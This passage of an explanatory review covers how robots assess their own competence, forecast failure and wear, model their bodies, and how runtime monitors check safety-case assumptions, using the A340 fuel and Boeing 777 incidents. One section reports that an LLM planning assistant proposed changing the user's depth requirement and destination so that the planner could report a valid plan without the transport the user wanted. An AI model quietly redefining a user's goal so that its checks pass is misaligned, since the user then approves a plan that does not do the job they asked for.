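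The thesis describes the overall result in two ways. In the abstract, Stringer reports a 55% average "increase" in agents completing their missions after every action had failed. In the conclusion, Stringer writes that an average of 55% of agents completed them. The tables support the second version, since 55% is the mean of 99%, 58% and 8%. They contain no results for agents without the new method, which Stringer would have needed to measure an increase. Such agents would not necessarily always fail, because an ordinary Gwendolen agent can already choose another plan from wherever it ends up.

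The experiments also did little to test whether the log can distinguish a lasting fault from bad luck, which is the purpose of the threshold. In the scenarios that Stringer describes, the threshold is one, so the agent changes a description after a single failure. This works well when every altered action fails consistently.

### When the robot's perception is wrong

Stringer did not test the method with noisy sensor data or, partly because of pandemic restrictions, on a physical robot. The method assumes that the agent perceives the results of its actions correctly. If a position sensor stops updating, the robot may reach waypoint 1 while the agent believes that it is still at 0. After enough attempts, the agent will wrongly conclude that the action has no effect and replace it with a detour. The detour will also appear to fail because the agent relies on the same sensor.

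*EMPIRIC* (2026) accounts for uncertain perception. Its agent considers many states of the world that fit its observations, and treats an expected result as missing only if it holds in fewer than half of them. If the agent expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it can gather more information before deciding whether to change its model of the glue. Stringer's agent has no such intermediate step, although the 2020 proposal included a "suspect" state between "functional" and "deprecated".

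Even with perfect sensors, a robot can describe an effect only in terms it already has. If it has no term for a slipping wheel, it may learn that a move ends in the wrong place but not that the floor is wet. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as an open problem: an unexpected effect may reveal a property missing from the robot's model, and the robot needs a way to find out which property matters.

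Stringer also aimed to preserve the system's safety properties while it learned and changed its plans, but acknowledges that the thesis did not entirely achieve this. The agent avoids experimenting with unfamiliar actions, which removes one source of danger. However, the original failure may already have violated a safety property, and Stringer did not verify the plans the program produced.

### Asking a person first

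Another option is to require human approval before changing the system's model of its capabilities. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes such a system, built for a modular production line in a laboratory. Its model lists what each machine can do and within what limits. When a user reported, "The conveyor is defective," a language model found the matching capability and proposed removing it. After the user approved the change, a formal planner found a way to do the job with other equipment. The language model also explains the changes it proposes, but the system relies on the formal planner to produce a valid plan.

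Vieira da Silva and colleagues ran 23 test cases, five of which required changes to the model. They repeated each of those five cases five times, and every run ended with a valid plan. All the tests involved the same production line. The system relied on the user to report faults and did not detect any itself.

Approval protects the model only if the person understands the proposal. In one test, the user asked for a product depth of 2 millimetres, but the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10. The system proposed changing the requirement to 5. In two of five runs, it also proposed changing the destination to the station where the product already was. The planner could then produce a valid plan without the transport the user wanted.

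The two approaches could work together. The robot could use a log like Stringer's to detect the failing action and stop relying on it, and a person could then decide whether the robot may use the new description. This would suit an inspection robot that can wait at its dock for an answer, but it would suit a Mars rover less well because commands from Earth can take a long time to arrive.

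## How does a robot judge whether it can still do a task?

A robot can use a log of failed actions to work out which actions have become unreliable, but its operator usually wants to know whether it can complete a whole task. The simplest way to forecast this is to multiply the success rates of the individual actions. If a delivery takes ten actions and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot should complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its deliveries.

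In *Can You Do This?* (2020), Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues describe a system that uses the success probabilities of simple actions to let a robot discuss its chances with a person before, during and after a mission. They demonstrated parts of it on a small humanoid robot. The operator can cancel the mission if the forecast beforehand is poor, and the robot can stop early if a forecast during the mission is poor. An assessment afterwards provides data for the next forecast.

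Multiplying success rates works only if the actions fail independently and the rates are up to date. A damaged camera violates both conditions, because it can make all ten actions fail together and it makes the old rates out of date.

A robot also has no success rates for a task it has never tried. *iAm.md* (2026) describes a language-model agent that assesses new tasks using a written description of the robot. In one simulation, the agent had to write a program to pick up a can and put it on a sofa. With the description, it finished in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp the can succeeded. Without the description, all 19 attempts failed and the agent ran out of time after 110 minutes. The agent learned from its failures, which are harmless in simulation but could be expensive on a real robot.

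### Checking the assumptions behind the robot's decisions

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, base the forecast on the assumptions built into the robot's decision-making software. One of their simulated robots must reach its charger within a time limit. Its mapping software assumes that the camera image has little noise, its path planner assumes that nothing else is moving, and its controller assumes that the wheels drive straight. For each assumption they can test, the programmers write an "alignment checker", a small program that reports how well the assumption holds. They are likely to miss some assumptions, so they also write "progress checkers", which measure things such as the robot's average speed.

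At any moment, the checkers' results form a list of numbers. The robot searches its records of past runs, including runs with faults, for the moments with the most similar lists. For each of those moments it calculates a ratio, η:

η = actual remaining time ÷ planned remaining time

The planned time is what the planner expects if all the assumptions hold, so η = 2 means that the rest of the task took twice as long as planned. The robot then applies each ratio to its present task:

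forecast total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η

Suppose that the robot has 300 seconds to reach its charger. It has used 60, and the planner expects the rest to take 100. The robot finds three similar moments and gives the closest match the most weight:

| η | Weight | Forecast total time | Within 300 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 180 seconds | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 260 seconds | Yes |
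| 3.0 | 0.2 | 360 seconds | No |

The weights of the successful forecasts add up to 0.8, so the robot gives itself an 80% chance of success.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger robot, on a simulated robot in a grid maze, and on a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks. They introduced problems such as camera noise, slow wheels and extra walls, and compared forecasts that used only alignment checkers, only progress checkers, or both, with random guessing as a baseline. All the forecasts eventually distinguished successes from failures, but those with alignment checkers did so earlier. When the charger robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, the alignment forecast fell immediately, but the progress forecast stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well.

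Two other tests went less well. In one, the researchers damaged the charger robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violated assumptions, but the robot still predicted success because its records contained only much milder wheel faults. In the other, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The alignment forecast remained too optimistic because the checker meant to detect such movement malfunctioned. The progress checkers revealed the problem within about 40 seconds, which is a good reason to use both kinds of checker.

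The method also takes a lot of work. For the charger robot, Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code for the decision-making software and more than 2,700 for the self-assessment. The forecast only covers whether the robot will finish on time, and a robot could do that by driving closer to people than its certificate allows.

A robot does not have to repeat its whole assessment at every step. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a fast statistical test to compare the robot's observations with its model's predictions. The robot makes a new forecast only when the test indicates that it needs one. They tried this method in a simulated delivery task.

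### How good is a forecast?

A robot's forecasts of its own success can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If a robot gives itself an 85% chance on each of 100 tasks and completes 60, its forecasts are 25 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across groups of similar forecasts.

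A robot that completes 70% of its tasks and always forecasts 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks to refuse. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, therefore measured both properties:

| Forecast | Charger robot: discrimination | Charger robot: calibration error | Real arm: discrimination | Real arm: calibration error |
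|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| With more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Recalibrated | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |

The recalibrated version uses Platt calibration, which fits a curve to convert each forecast into a more realistic probability. This almost eliminated the calibration error on the real arm but did not improve discrimination, because the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order.

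Cao and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the original forecast was correct. One of its inputs is how closely the current situation resembles the training data, which could help with cases like the badly damaged wheels. On the real arm, the second model had a discrimination score of 0.948 and a calibration error of 2.6%. The 0.948 measures how well the model separates correct forecasts from wrong ones, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.774 in the table, which measures how well successes are separated from failures.

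To act on a forecast, the robot needs a threshold probability of failure above which it refuses the task. A stricter threshold prevents more failures but also makes the robot refuse more tasks it could have completed. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the robot should refuse whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%. The real arm could not have applied this rule with its original forecasts, because they were off by an average of 24 percentage points.

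The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot would fail 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its monitor detects 80% of failures but also stops 20% of tasks that would have succeeded. The monitor catches 80 failures and needlessly stops 180 tasks, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. If the robot would fail half its tasks, 80% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A monitor tested on a robot that often fails can therefore seem much more trustworthy than it will be on a reliable one. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) covers further measures, including the difference between predicted and actual completion time.

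### Robots driven by large learned models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models assign a probability to each possible movement, so the probability of the chosen movement seems to be a ready-made measure of confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested this measure on four models in simulation. It was usually best calibrated around the middle of a task, after which calibration levelled off or got worse. The probability concerns only the next movement, so a robot that has broken a glass may still assign a high probability to the right way of closing its gripper. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error, in some cases by about 40%.

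In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) found that the confidence of one such model, OpenVLA, separated successes from failures no better than guessing on ten simulated tasks, with a discrimination score of 0.45. Training the model to be more confident in attempts that would succeed raised the score to 0.74, but the average number of successes in 100 test runs fell from 58 to 55.

Godwin also trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the model's internal values, without changing the model. The classifier scored 0.64, and the difference from 0.74 was not statistically significant. For a certified robot, the classifier has the advantage of leaving the controller as the assessors approved it, whereas Godwin's main method changes the controller to monitor it.

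The detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reads a model's internal values. The researchers trained it on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, because a detector trained on what follows may learn only to recognise failures that have already happened. They counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the failure. Their score is the average share of failures detected as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each task would score 20%.

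| Test | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| Simulation, new skills | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The detector outperformed the older methods on unfamiliar tasks in most tests, but on the real robot it was only slightly better than random alarms. The scores also depend on the failure times that a language model labelled from the videos.

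Podolinsky and colleagues let the user choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. A statistical procedure then searches for an alarm threshold that meets both targets with at least 90% confidence. In 14 simulated experiments, it found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of them, depending on the targets. This result shows the user before deployment that the detector isn't good enough for the job. When the procedure did return a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

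The guarantee applies only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues changed the tasks, but wear can also break this condition on a familiar task, because the worn robot no longer moves like the one that produced the data. The guarantee would then need fresh data from the worn robot.

### Forecasting wear

Engineers use prognostics to predict beyond a single task by estimating a part's remaining useful life, the time until the part no longer meets a stated requirement. They measure something that changes with wear, such as the looseness of a joint, the capacity of a fully charged battery or the error of a sensor at each calibration. They then fit a trend to the measurements and calculate when it will reach the limit set by the requirement. For a certified robot, that limit should come from the safety case, because a joint may still move long after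 it has become too loose for the inspections the assessors approved.

Suppose that the safety case allows an arm joint 1.0 millimetre of play. The joint had 0.4 millimetres when new and has 0.7 after 600 hours, so the play has grown by 0.05 millimetres per 100 hours. If that continues:

remaining useful life = (1.0 − 0.7) ÷ 0.05 × 100 = 600 hours

But the future rate is uncertain, because the robot may carry heavier loads and a loose joint may wear faster. Suppose the middle estimate is 0.05 and engineers are 90% confident that the rate will be between 0.04 and 0.10, with a 5% chance that it will be lower and a 5% chance that it will be higher. That range gives a remaining life of 300 to 750 hours.

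The robot is about to start a 400-hour mission on an offshore platform. If the operator accepts a risk of at most 5% that the joint will pass its limit, the robot can work for only 300 hours before somebody services the joint. The middle estimate of 600 hours is longer than the mission, but half of such joints will have passed the limit by then, and the risk at 400 hours is already between 5% and 50%. New measurements during the mission could narrow the range and justify a longer stay.

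### Learning a model of the body

A robot can't predict from a wear trend that a leg will suddenly snap. It can detect such damage by comparing its movements with the predictions of a model of its body. If a command should tilt the robot by 5 degrees and it tilts by 12, the floor may be slippery. If the mismatch persists on different floors, the body has probably changed, and the robot can fit the model to the new data.

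Researchers at Cornell University demonstrated this in 2006 with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and no initial model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, measured how its body tilted and generated 15 candidate models of its body that could explain the result. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would best show which models were wrong. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, produced a model with a shorter leg and developed a new gait. It built more accurate models this way than with random movements. After the damage, though, it could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, not how they were connected.

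Later robots learned their shape from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether the robot's body would occupy a given point in space. The model was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace and could help locate damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) needed only a brief video of the robot moving, and their robot could detect abnormalities and recover from damage. If several robots are in view, a robot first has to identify itself. The humanoid in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) does this by looking for the body that moves in response to its commands.

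A damaged robot could make the damage worse if it makes experimental movements to diagnose it. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids these movements by having the robot walk with its normal gait. Software compares data from a motion sensor with simulations of different combinations of missing or faulty legs. The method identified damage from data collected on slopes, sand and rocky ground.

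A robot can also adjust its controller without modelling the damage. However, *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that such methods often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like a simulation of the intact one. A new body model can handle larger changes, and engineers can inspect it.

Refitting can also hide gradual wear, because a model updated every week will always match the worn body. The robot should therefore keep a copy of the model it had on the day of its assessment and compare later models with it.

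### When damage affects the sensors

A robot may be unable to assess its own damage, because an impact that breaks a leg may also damage the camera or motion sensor needed to detect the break. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested part of this problem in *Robust Visual Embodiment* by adding blur and two kinds of noise to the images from which a robot learns its shape. The error in the body model rose three- to fivefold. Hu and colleagues' method, which finds the robot by its colour, also did poorly against cluttered backgrounds. With leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment behind the robot, the method's outline had an overlap score of only 15% to 25% with the true one.

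Rezvani and colleagues restored most of the accuracy by filtering the images, and they raised the overlap to between 67% and 71% with a neural network trained to recognise the robot. But they had added the noise themselves and used a different filter for each kind of noise. A damaged robot would first have to identify what was wrong with its images, and no filter can recover the view from a camera that has stopped working.

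The experiments with assumption-alignment tracking were more encouraging for forecasts than for diagnosis. Camera noise often made the charger robot's checkers wrongly report that its wheels were faulty, but the extra violations still lowered the forecast, and the robot correctly predicted trouble. Overlapping checks can also prevent a false alarm. When the light changed slightly during one of the real arm's runs, two checkers reported violations, but others confirmed that all the blocks were still visible, and the arm correctly predicted success.

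The dangerous case is a sensor fault that makes everything look normal, such as a tilt sensor stuck at "level". Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all use that sensor. The robot needs an independent measurement, such as a camera view of the horizon, or a test with a known answer, such as leaning by 5 degrees and checking that the reading changes. If the sensor's reading conflicts with either check, the conflict may not show whether the leg or the sensor is broken, but it is enough evidence for the robot to stop relying on its forecast.

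## How are the assumptions behind a certificate monitored?

A certificate rests on assumptions that must hold during every task, whereas a forecast covers only one. Rushby's formula lists those assumptions so that software can check some of them while the machine works. The usual technique is runtime verification. Engineers write a rule in temporal logic, and a program converts it into a monitor that checks the stream of sensor readings and messages against the rule. Fisher and colleagues note that this is the only formal verification technique that can run while a system is in service.

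### Checking a rule second by second

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, applied the technique to a simulated aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and direction from camera images. If the aircraft points in the wrong direction for too long, it may roll off the edge. A simplified version of one of their rules is:

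□(error > 10° → ♦≤3 s error ≤ 8°)

The error is the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, and the arrow means "if … then". As in the antenna example, the square means "always" and the diamond means "within the stated time". Whenever the error exceeds 10°, it must therefore return to 8° or less within three seconds. With one reading a second, the monitor could have reached these verdicts by second 7:

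| Second | Error | Verdict for this second | Time of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4° | Satisfied | Second 0 |
| 1 | 12° | Satisfied | Second 3 |
| 2 | 11° | Satisfied | Second 3 |
| 3 | 7° | Satisfied | Second 3 |
| 4 | 13° | Violated | Second 7 |
| 5 | 12° | Undecided | Second 8 at the latest |
| 6 | 11° | Undecided | Second 9 at the latest |
| 7 | 9° | Satisfied | Second 7 |

At second 1 the error is too large, but the aircraft has until second 4 to correct it, so the monitor has to wait. It does not have to wait at second 0 or second 7, because an error below 10° sets no deadline. The large error at second 4 must be corrected by second 7, but the reading then is 9°, which is still above 8°. This one violation breaks the whole rule, because the rule begins with "always". Without a violation, the rule would have stayed undecided until the aircraft finished taxiing.

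Because of the wait, an alarm can come too late to be useful. The original rule is meant to raise an alarm if a large error persists for more than 10 seconds, and another rule limits the aircraft to 5 metres a second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10° off course would move 5 × 10 × sin 10°, or almost 9 metres, sideways before the alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, warns more generally that monitoring a robot gives limited protection when it detects a deviation too late.

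### What a monitor can and cannot detect

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "never leave the runway". If an aircraft leaves the runway, the readings up to that moment prove that it broke the rule, and nothing it does later can change that.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a fuel pump eventually runs. A monitor can confirm this when the pump starts, but it can never detect a violation, because a pump that has been idle for ten hours might start in the next minute. If the pump must run again and again forever, the monitor can neither confirm the rule nor detect a violation. Researchers disagree about which properties count as monitorable, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for comparing three of the main definitions.

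A deadline solves the problem for most machines. Rushby gives the example that fuel pumps should run at least once an hour:

□♦≤1 h pump runs

An hour without pumping proves a violation, because the deadline replaces the requirement that something good eventually happens with the requirement that an hour never passes without pumping. Whoever chooses the deadline should base it on how long the engines can safely run without a transfer.

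### The Airbus that could not reach its own fuel

Rushby's example comes from a flight on 8 February 2005, when an Airbus A340 on its way from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine with more than 25,000 kg of fuel on board. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own tank, which a computer refilled from the other tanks. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), concluded that this computer had stopped being able to send commands to the pumps and valves at 19:34, almost eight hours earlier. The fuel for engine 1 then ran down without any warning to the pilots:

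| Time (UTC) | Fuel in engine 1's tank | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Refill from the centre tank, or a warning |
| 21:14 | 14,000 kg | Another warning of the failed refill |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Transfer from the tail tank, or a warning |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Transfer from an outer wing tank, or a warning |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low-fuel warning |
| 03:28 | 0 kg | (Engine 1 lost power) |

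Twelve minutes later engine 4 began to fail as well. The captain opened valves that let the engines share fuel, engine 4 recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

The aircraft had two of these computers. Each rated its own health from 0 (best) to 7 (worst), and the healthier one took control. The second should have taken over when the first could no longer send commands, but the AAIB thought an earlier fault had probably given the second a worse rating. Investigators could not establish either rating, and both computers later passed bench tests.

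The rating scale made this outcome possible. A computer whose command outputs had failed, leaving it unable to control anything, received a 4. It therefore outranked a computer whose two internal processors disagreed, which received a 5. These disagreements were common, and the AAIB traced them to a minor timing problem in which the processors' clocks were out of step. The scale measured the seriousness of internal faults, but the computer's ability to move fuel mattered more.

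The failed computer still correctly calculated that a valve should open, received no confirmation and recorded the valve as stuck. But it could send warnings only over its own data connections, which had also failed. A separate low-fuel sensor could have warned the pilots, but the warning system used that sensor only if both computers had failed. The AAIB recommended that low-fuel warnings be independent of the system that controls and measures the fuel.

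An independent monitor with Rushby's one-hour rule would have raised an alarm by 20:34, nearly seven hours before the engine failed. Between 19:41 and 21:14, engine 1 used about 34 kg of fuel a minute. The computer normally added 1,000 kg at a time, so transfers should have come about every half hour and the one-hour limit would have left a reasonable margin. Once the centre tank was empty, however, the rule would have raised false alarms. A better rule would apply only while that tank contained fuel:

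□(centre tank not empty → ♦≤1 h fuel transfer)

The monitor would also have to measure the fuel that arrived. If it had counted the computer's commands, everything would have seemed normal.

### Assumption, anomaly and safety monitors

Rushby distinguishes three kinds of monitor, which get their rules from different places:

| Monitor | Source of its rules | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption monitor | The assumptions stated in the safety case | A reason for trusting the system no longer holds, though the current task may not depend on it |
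| Anomaly monitor | The system's behaviour during testing | There may be a fault, or the system may be in a situation that nobody tested |
| Safety monitor | The safety case's claims about hazards | The system is unsafe or close to it |

Anomaly monitors can detect problems that nobody listed in the safety case. The idea comes from computer security, where software raises an alarm if a program starts to behave unusually, perhaps because of a virus. Security engineers can work out a program's normal behaviour by analysing its code, but if a certified system has a hidden bug, this analysis would treat the bug's effects as normal. Rushby therefore suggests recording normal behaviour during tests, when engineers would notice and correct most faults. For example, a tool called Daikon observes a running program and infers relationships that always hold, such as one value never exceeding another.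 An alarm may mean only that the tests were incomplete, so it may be best just to log it for engineers to examine.

Safety monitors need rules about the whole system. Rushby argues that monitoring the detailed requirements for each piece of software adds little. Developers of critical aircraft software already test it very thoroughly against those requirements, so violations are rare. The software can also meet all of them while the aircraft gets into trouble, because the requirements may be wrong. In Rushby's view, this happened on the A340, and a monitor for the detailed requirements would have found nothing. The argument is weaker for a robot whose software has not been tested as thoroughly, and it does not apply to a neural network that has no detailed requirements.

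Rushby makes an exception for the connections between components. Rules about these connections may be too detailed to appear in a safety case, but checking them can show that two components no longer work together, even though each still works on its own.

### Could a monitor have prevented the Boeing 777 upset?

A monitor cannot check some assumptions directly. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 that pitched up near Perth in August 2005. The designers had assumed that at most one of the motion unit's accelerometers would be faulty. No instrument measures how many are faulty, so software has to infer the number from their readings, and a faulty accelerometer can produce plausible readings.

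The official investigation supports this general point but gives a different account of the incident. Rushby wrote that the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), found that one accelerometer had failed in June 2001 and produced false high values. The unit recorded the failure and stopped using that accelerometer, but its software did not check the record after a restart. When a second accelerometer failed in 2005, the unit excluded it and started using the first one again. The upset began about a second later.

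The unit had therefore detected both faults. A monitor could not have checked the assumption in general, but it could have checked a narrower rule for each accelerometer:

□(recorded as failed → not in use)

Nobody had anticipated the need for this rule. The certification tests never included a high-value failure followed by a restart and another large failure. The bug had existed since the original software, but other functions in version 3 suppressed its effect. Version 4, released in 1998 with changes to make repairs easier, exposed it again. After the incident, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to go back to version 3.

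The upset was less severe because the main flight computer compared the unit's values with those from a backup unit and limited the effect of extreme ones. Boeing had considered this check unnecessary, since analysis during development indicated that such values could not occur, but kept it anyway. This is a good argument for keeping simple checks on events thought to be impossible, because that belief is also an assumption.

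*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper about the incident, also points out that failures in a system with backup parts can go unnoticed because the system keeps working. The 777 recorded a maintenance message about the first accelerometer, but the airline did not have to replace the unit, and Boeing described replacement as an economic decision rather than a safety one. An assumption monitor would be more useful if it reported both whether the assumption still held and how many more failures the system could tolerate.

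### From a safety case to a monitor

To turn a line of a safety case into a monitor, an engineer has to choose signals, limits and the conditions under which the rule applies. Suppose that the safety case for the taxiing aircraft states that it will stay on the runway while the automatic system steers it. The engineer might write:

□((system on ∧ taxiing) → distance from centre line < 40 feet)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula is precise, but it may no longer mean the same as the original sentence.

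Engineers may set the limit according to what the system can do instead of what is safe. In the taxiing simulation, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within a sufficiently large limit. The 40-foot limit gave satisfactory results only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because the network had not learned to deal with darker images or the aircraft's shadow. An engineer could avoid most alarms by raising the limit, but He and colleagues point out that the aircraft might then leave the runway. A safe limit has to be based on the runway's width and the position of the aircraft's wheels.

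The signal may also differ from what the safety case describes. In the simulation, the distance from the centre line was the neural network's own estimate. If the network wrongly estimated a distance of zero, the aircraft could roll onto the grass without triggering an alarm. The researchers say a more realistic study would add other signals, such as satellite positioning and runway maps. These would let the monitor check the aircraft's position independently.

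Even the logic can be wrong. The published version of the rule about the aircraft's direction is:

□(|error| > 10° U[0 s, 9 s] |error| ≤ 8°)

The vertical bars mean that the direction of the error does not matter, and U means "until". At every moment, the error must either be 8° or less, or stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less within 9 seconds. A single 9° reading meets neither condition, so it would violate the formula immediately. But according to the written description, the rule should raise an alarm only when a large error persists. The "if … then" version used for the table above avoids this mistake. Engineers could find such mistakes by testing each formula on short examples with known answers.

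A good translation can also make an assumption more precise. The neural network needs a clear camera image, but a monitor that reacted to every speck of dirt on the lens would cause many false alarms. Using simulations, He and colleagues found that dirt affected the steering most in areas near the horizon and near the front wheel. Their monitor gives more weight to dirt in those areas, ignores brief obstructions and distinguishes darkness from a dirty lens.

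Limits that are correct for one task can become wrong when the machine's task changes. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) discusses guidance for robots that share a workplace with people. Experts assess a particular task and decide how fast the robot may move and how far it must stay from a person, and a monitor enforces those limits. If a worker teaches the robot a new task that involves a sharp tool, the old distance may be too short, even though the monitor still enforces it correctly.

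### Monitoring tools in use

Engineers have used runtime verification on real machines. One of the best-known tools, R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), can run as software or on a separate reprogrammable chip, where it takes no processing time from the machine's main computer. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that R2U2 and another tool, Copilot, have both flown as part of an aircraft's systems. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) cites projects on NASA's humanoid Robonaut2, a research rocket and a small satellite.

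*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor on a chip in the unmanned aircraft superARTIS. The monitor's developers could test their rules on recorded flight data before converting them into hardware. These tests are useful for catching rules that are clearly wrong, such as one that raises an alarm on every normal flight. But recordings of normal flights cannot show that a monitor detects dangerous ones, so engineers also need recordings or simulations of faults.

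*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) presents a new version of a monitoring tool for the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. This version can monitor both messages that programs publish continuously, such as position readings, and exchanges in which a program answers an individual request.

These demonstrations show that the tools work on real hardware, but they do not establish how many faults a monitor will detect in general. In the taxiing study, He and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor the computing power used. For a simple rule, both depend largely on how often the monitor takes a reading and how long it has to keep past readings.

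Suppose that a monitor checks for a fault at regular intervals and the fault starts at a random time. If the fault is shorter than the interval, the probability of detecting it is the length of the fault divided by the interval. The A340's flight recorder, for example, recorded the status of the fuel computers every four seconds, so it could have missed a fault that lasted up to three seconds:

| Length of fault | Chance of detection, one check every 4 seconds | Chance of detection, 10 checks a second |
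|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | About 1% | 50% |
| 1 second | 25% | 100% |
| 3 seconds | 75% | 100% |

R2U2 typically runs at one or ten checks a second. At ten checks a second, a monitor that stored every reading would need space for 90 readings for a 9-second rule and 36,000 for a one-hour rule. Better designs need much less memory. For example, to check that fuel has moved within the past hour, a monitor only has to store the time of the last transfer.

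### When the monitor is wrong

Ferguson and colleagues consider how lost, repeated, corrupted or out-of-order messages can make a monitor give the wrong verdict. They cite drones on which lost data caused false readings, so engineers had to adjust the monitors by hand. The effect depends on the rule being checked. If the rule is that the aircraft never goes more than 40 feet from the centre line, a lost message can hide a violation but cannot create one. If the rule requires a fuel transfer every hour, a lost message can cause a false alarm. A repeated message makes no difference to the 40-foot rule, but it could cause a false alarm under a rule that allows only three brief errors in 20 seconds.

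*ROSMonitoring 2.0* handles messages that arrive out of order by sorting them by when the robot published them. This works only if the messages within each channel arrive in order. The monitor may also have to wait for late messages, which delays its verdict.

Old data is dangerous because it can look normal. Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 metre a second while the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. If the monitor's data is half a second old, the two are 1.3 metres closer than the monitor calculates. Each reading should therefore include a timestamp, and the monitor should treat a reading that is too old as unknown rather than safe.

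A monitor with a badly chosen limit can cause harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to regain control of an Airbus A300 that was rolling at more than 40° a second. The display system's software treated this roll rate as an instrument error and reset itself, so the pilots lost their flight displays. The designers had apparently assumed that a reading outside the normal range must be false, even though a monitor is most valuable when the situation is abnormal.

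Frequent false alarms can also make operators take warnings less seriously. On the A340, faults in the fuel computers had become so routine that pilots reset them and thought little more about it. The airline had stopped requiring pilots to write down a single fault if the reset worked. When one computer could not be reset on the way to London, the crew were not particularly concerned.

The monitor's own software can fail too. Each of the A340's fuel computers contained a separate processor that was supposed to shut off the computer's outputs if a low-fuel warning was missing, so that the other computer could take over. A programming error in the installed version had removed the processor's ability to shut off the outputs. Some tools reduce this risk with mathematical proofs, but the proofs may not rule out every error. Copilot's checks, for example, can rule out certain arithmetic errors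 in a monitor but do not prove that the monitor implements the rule correctly.

Engineers can find some of these faults by deliberately breaking the system and checking that the monitor responds. After the Boeing 777 incident, the maker of the motion unit tested its new software by making several internal parts fail and restarting the unit. The same test could have revealed the original bug before the aircraft entered service, but only if somebody had thought to try those failures in that order.

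## How are learned components monitored when there is no full specification?

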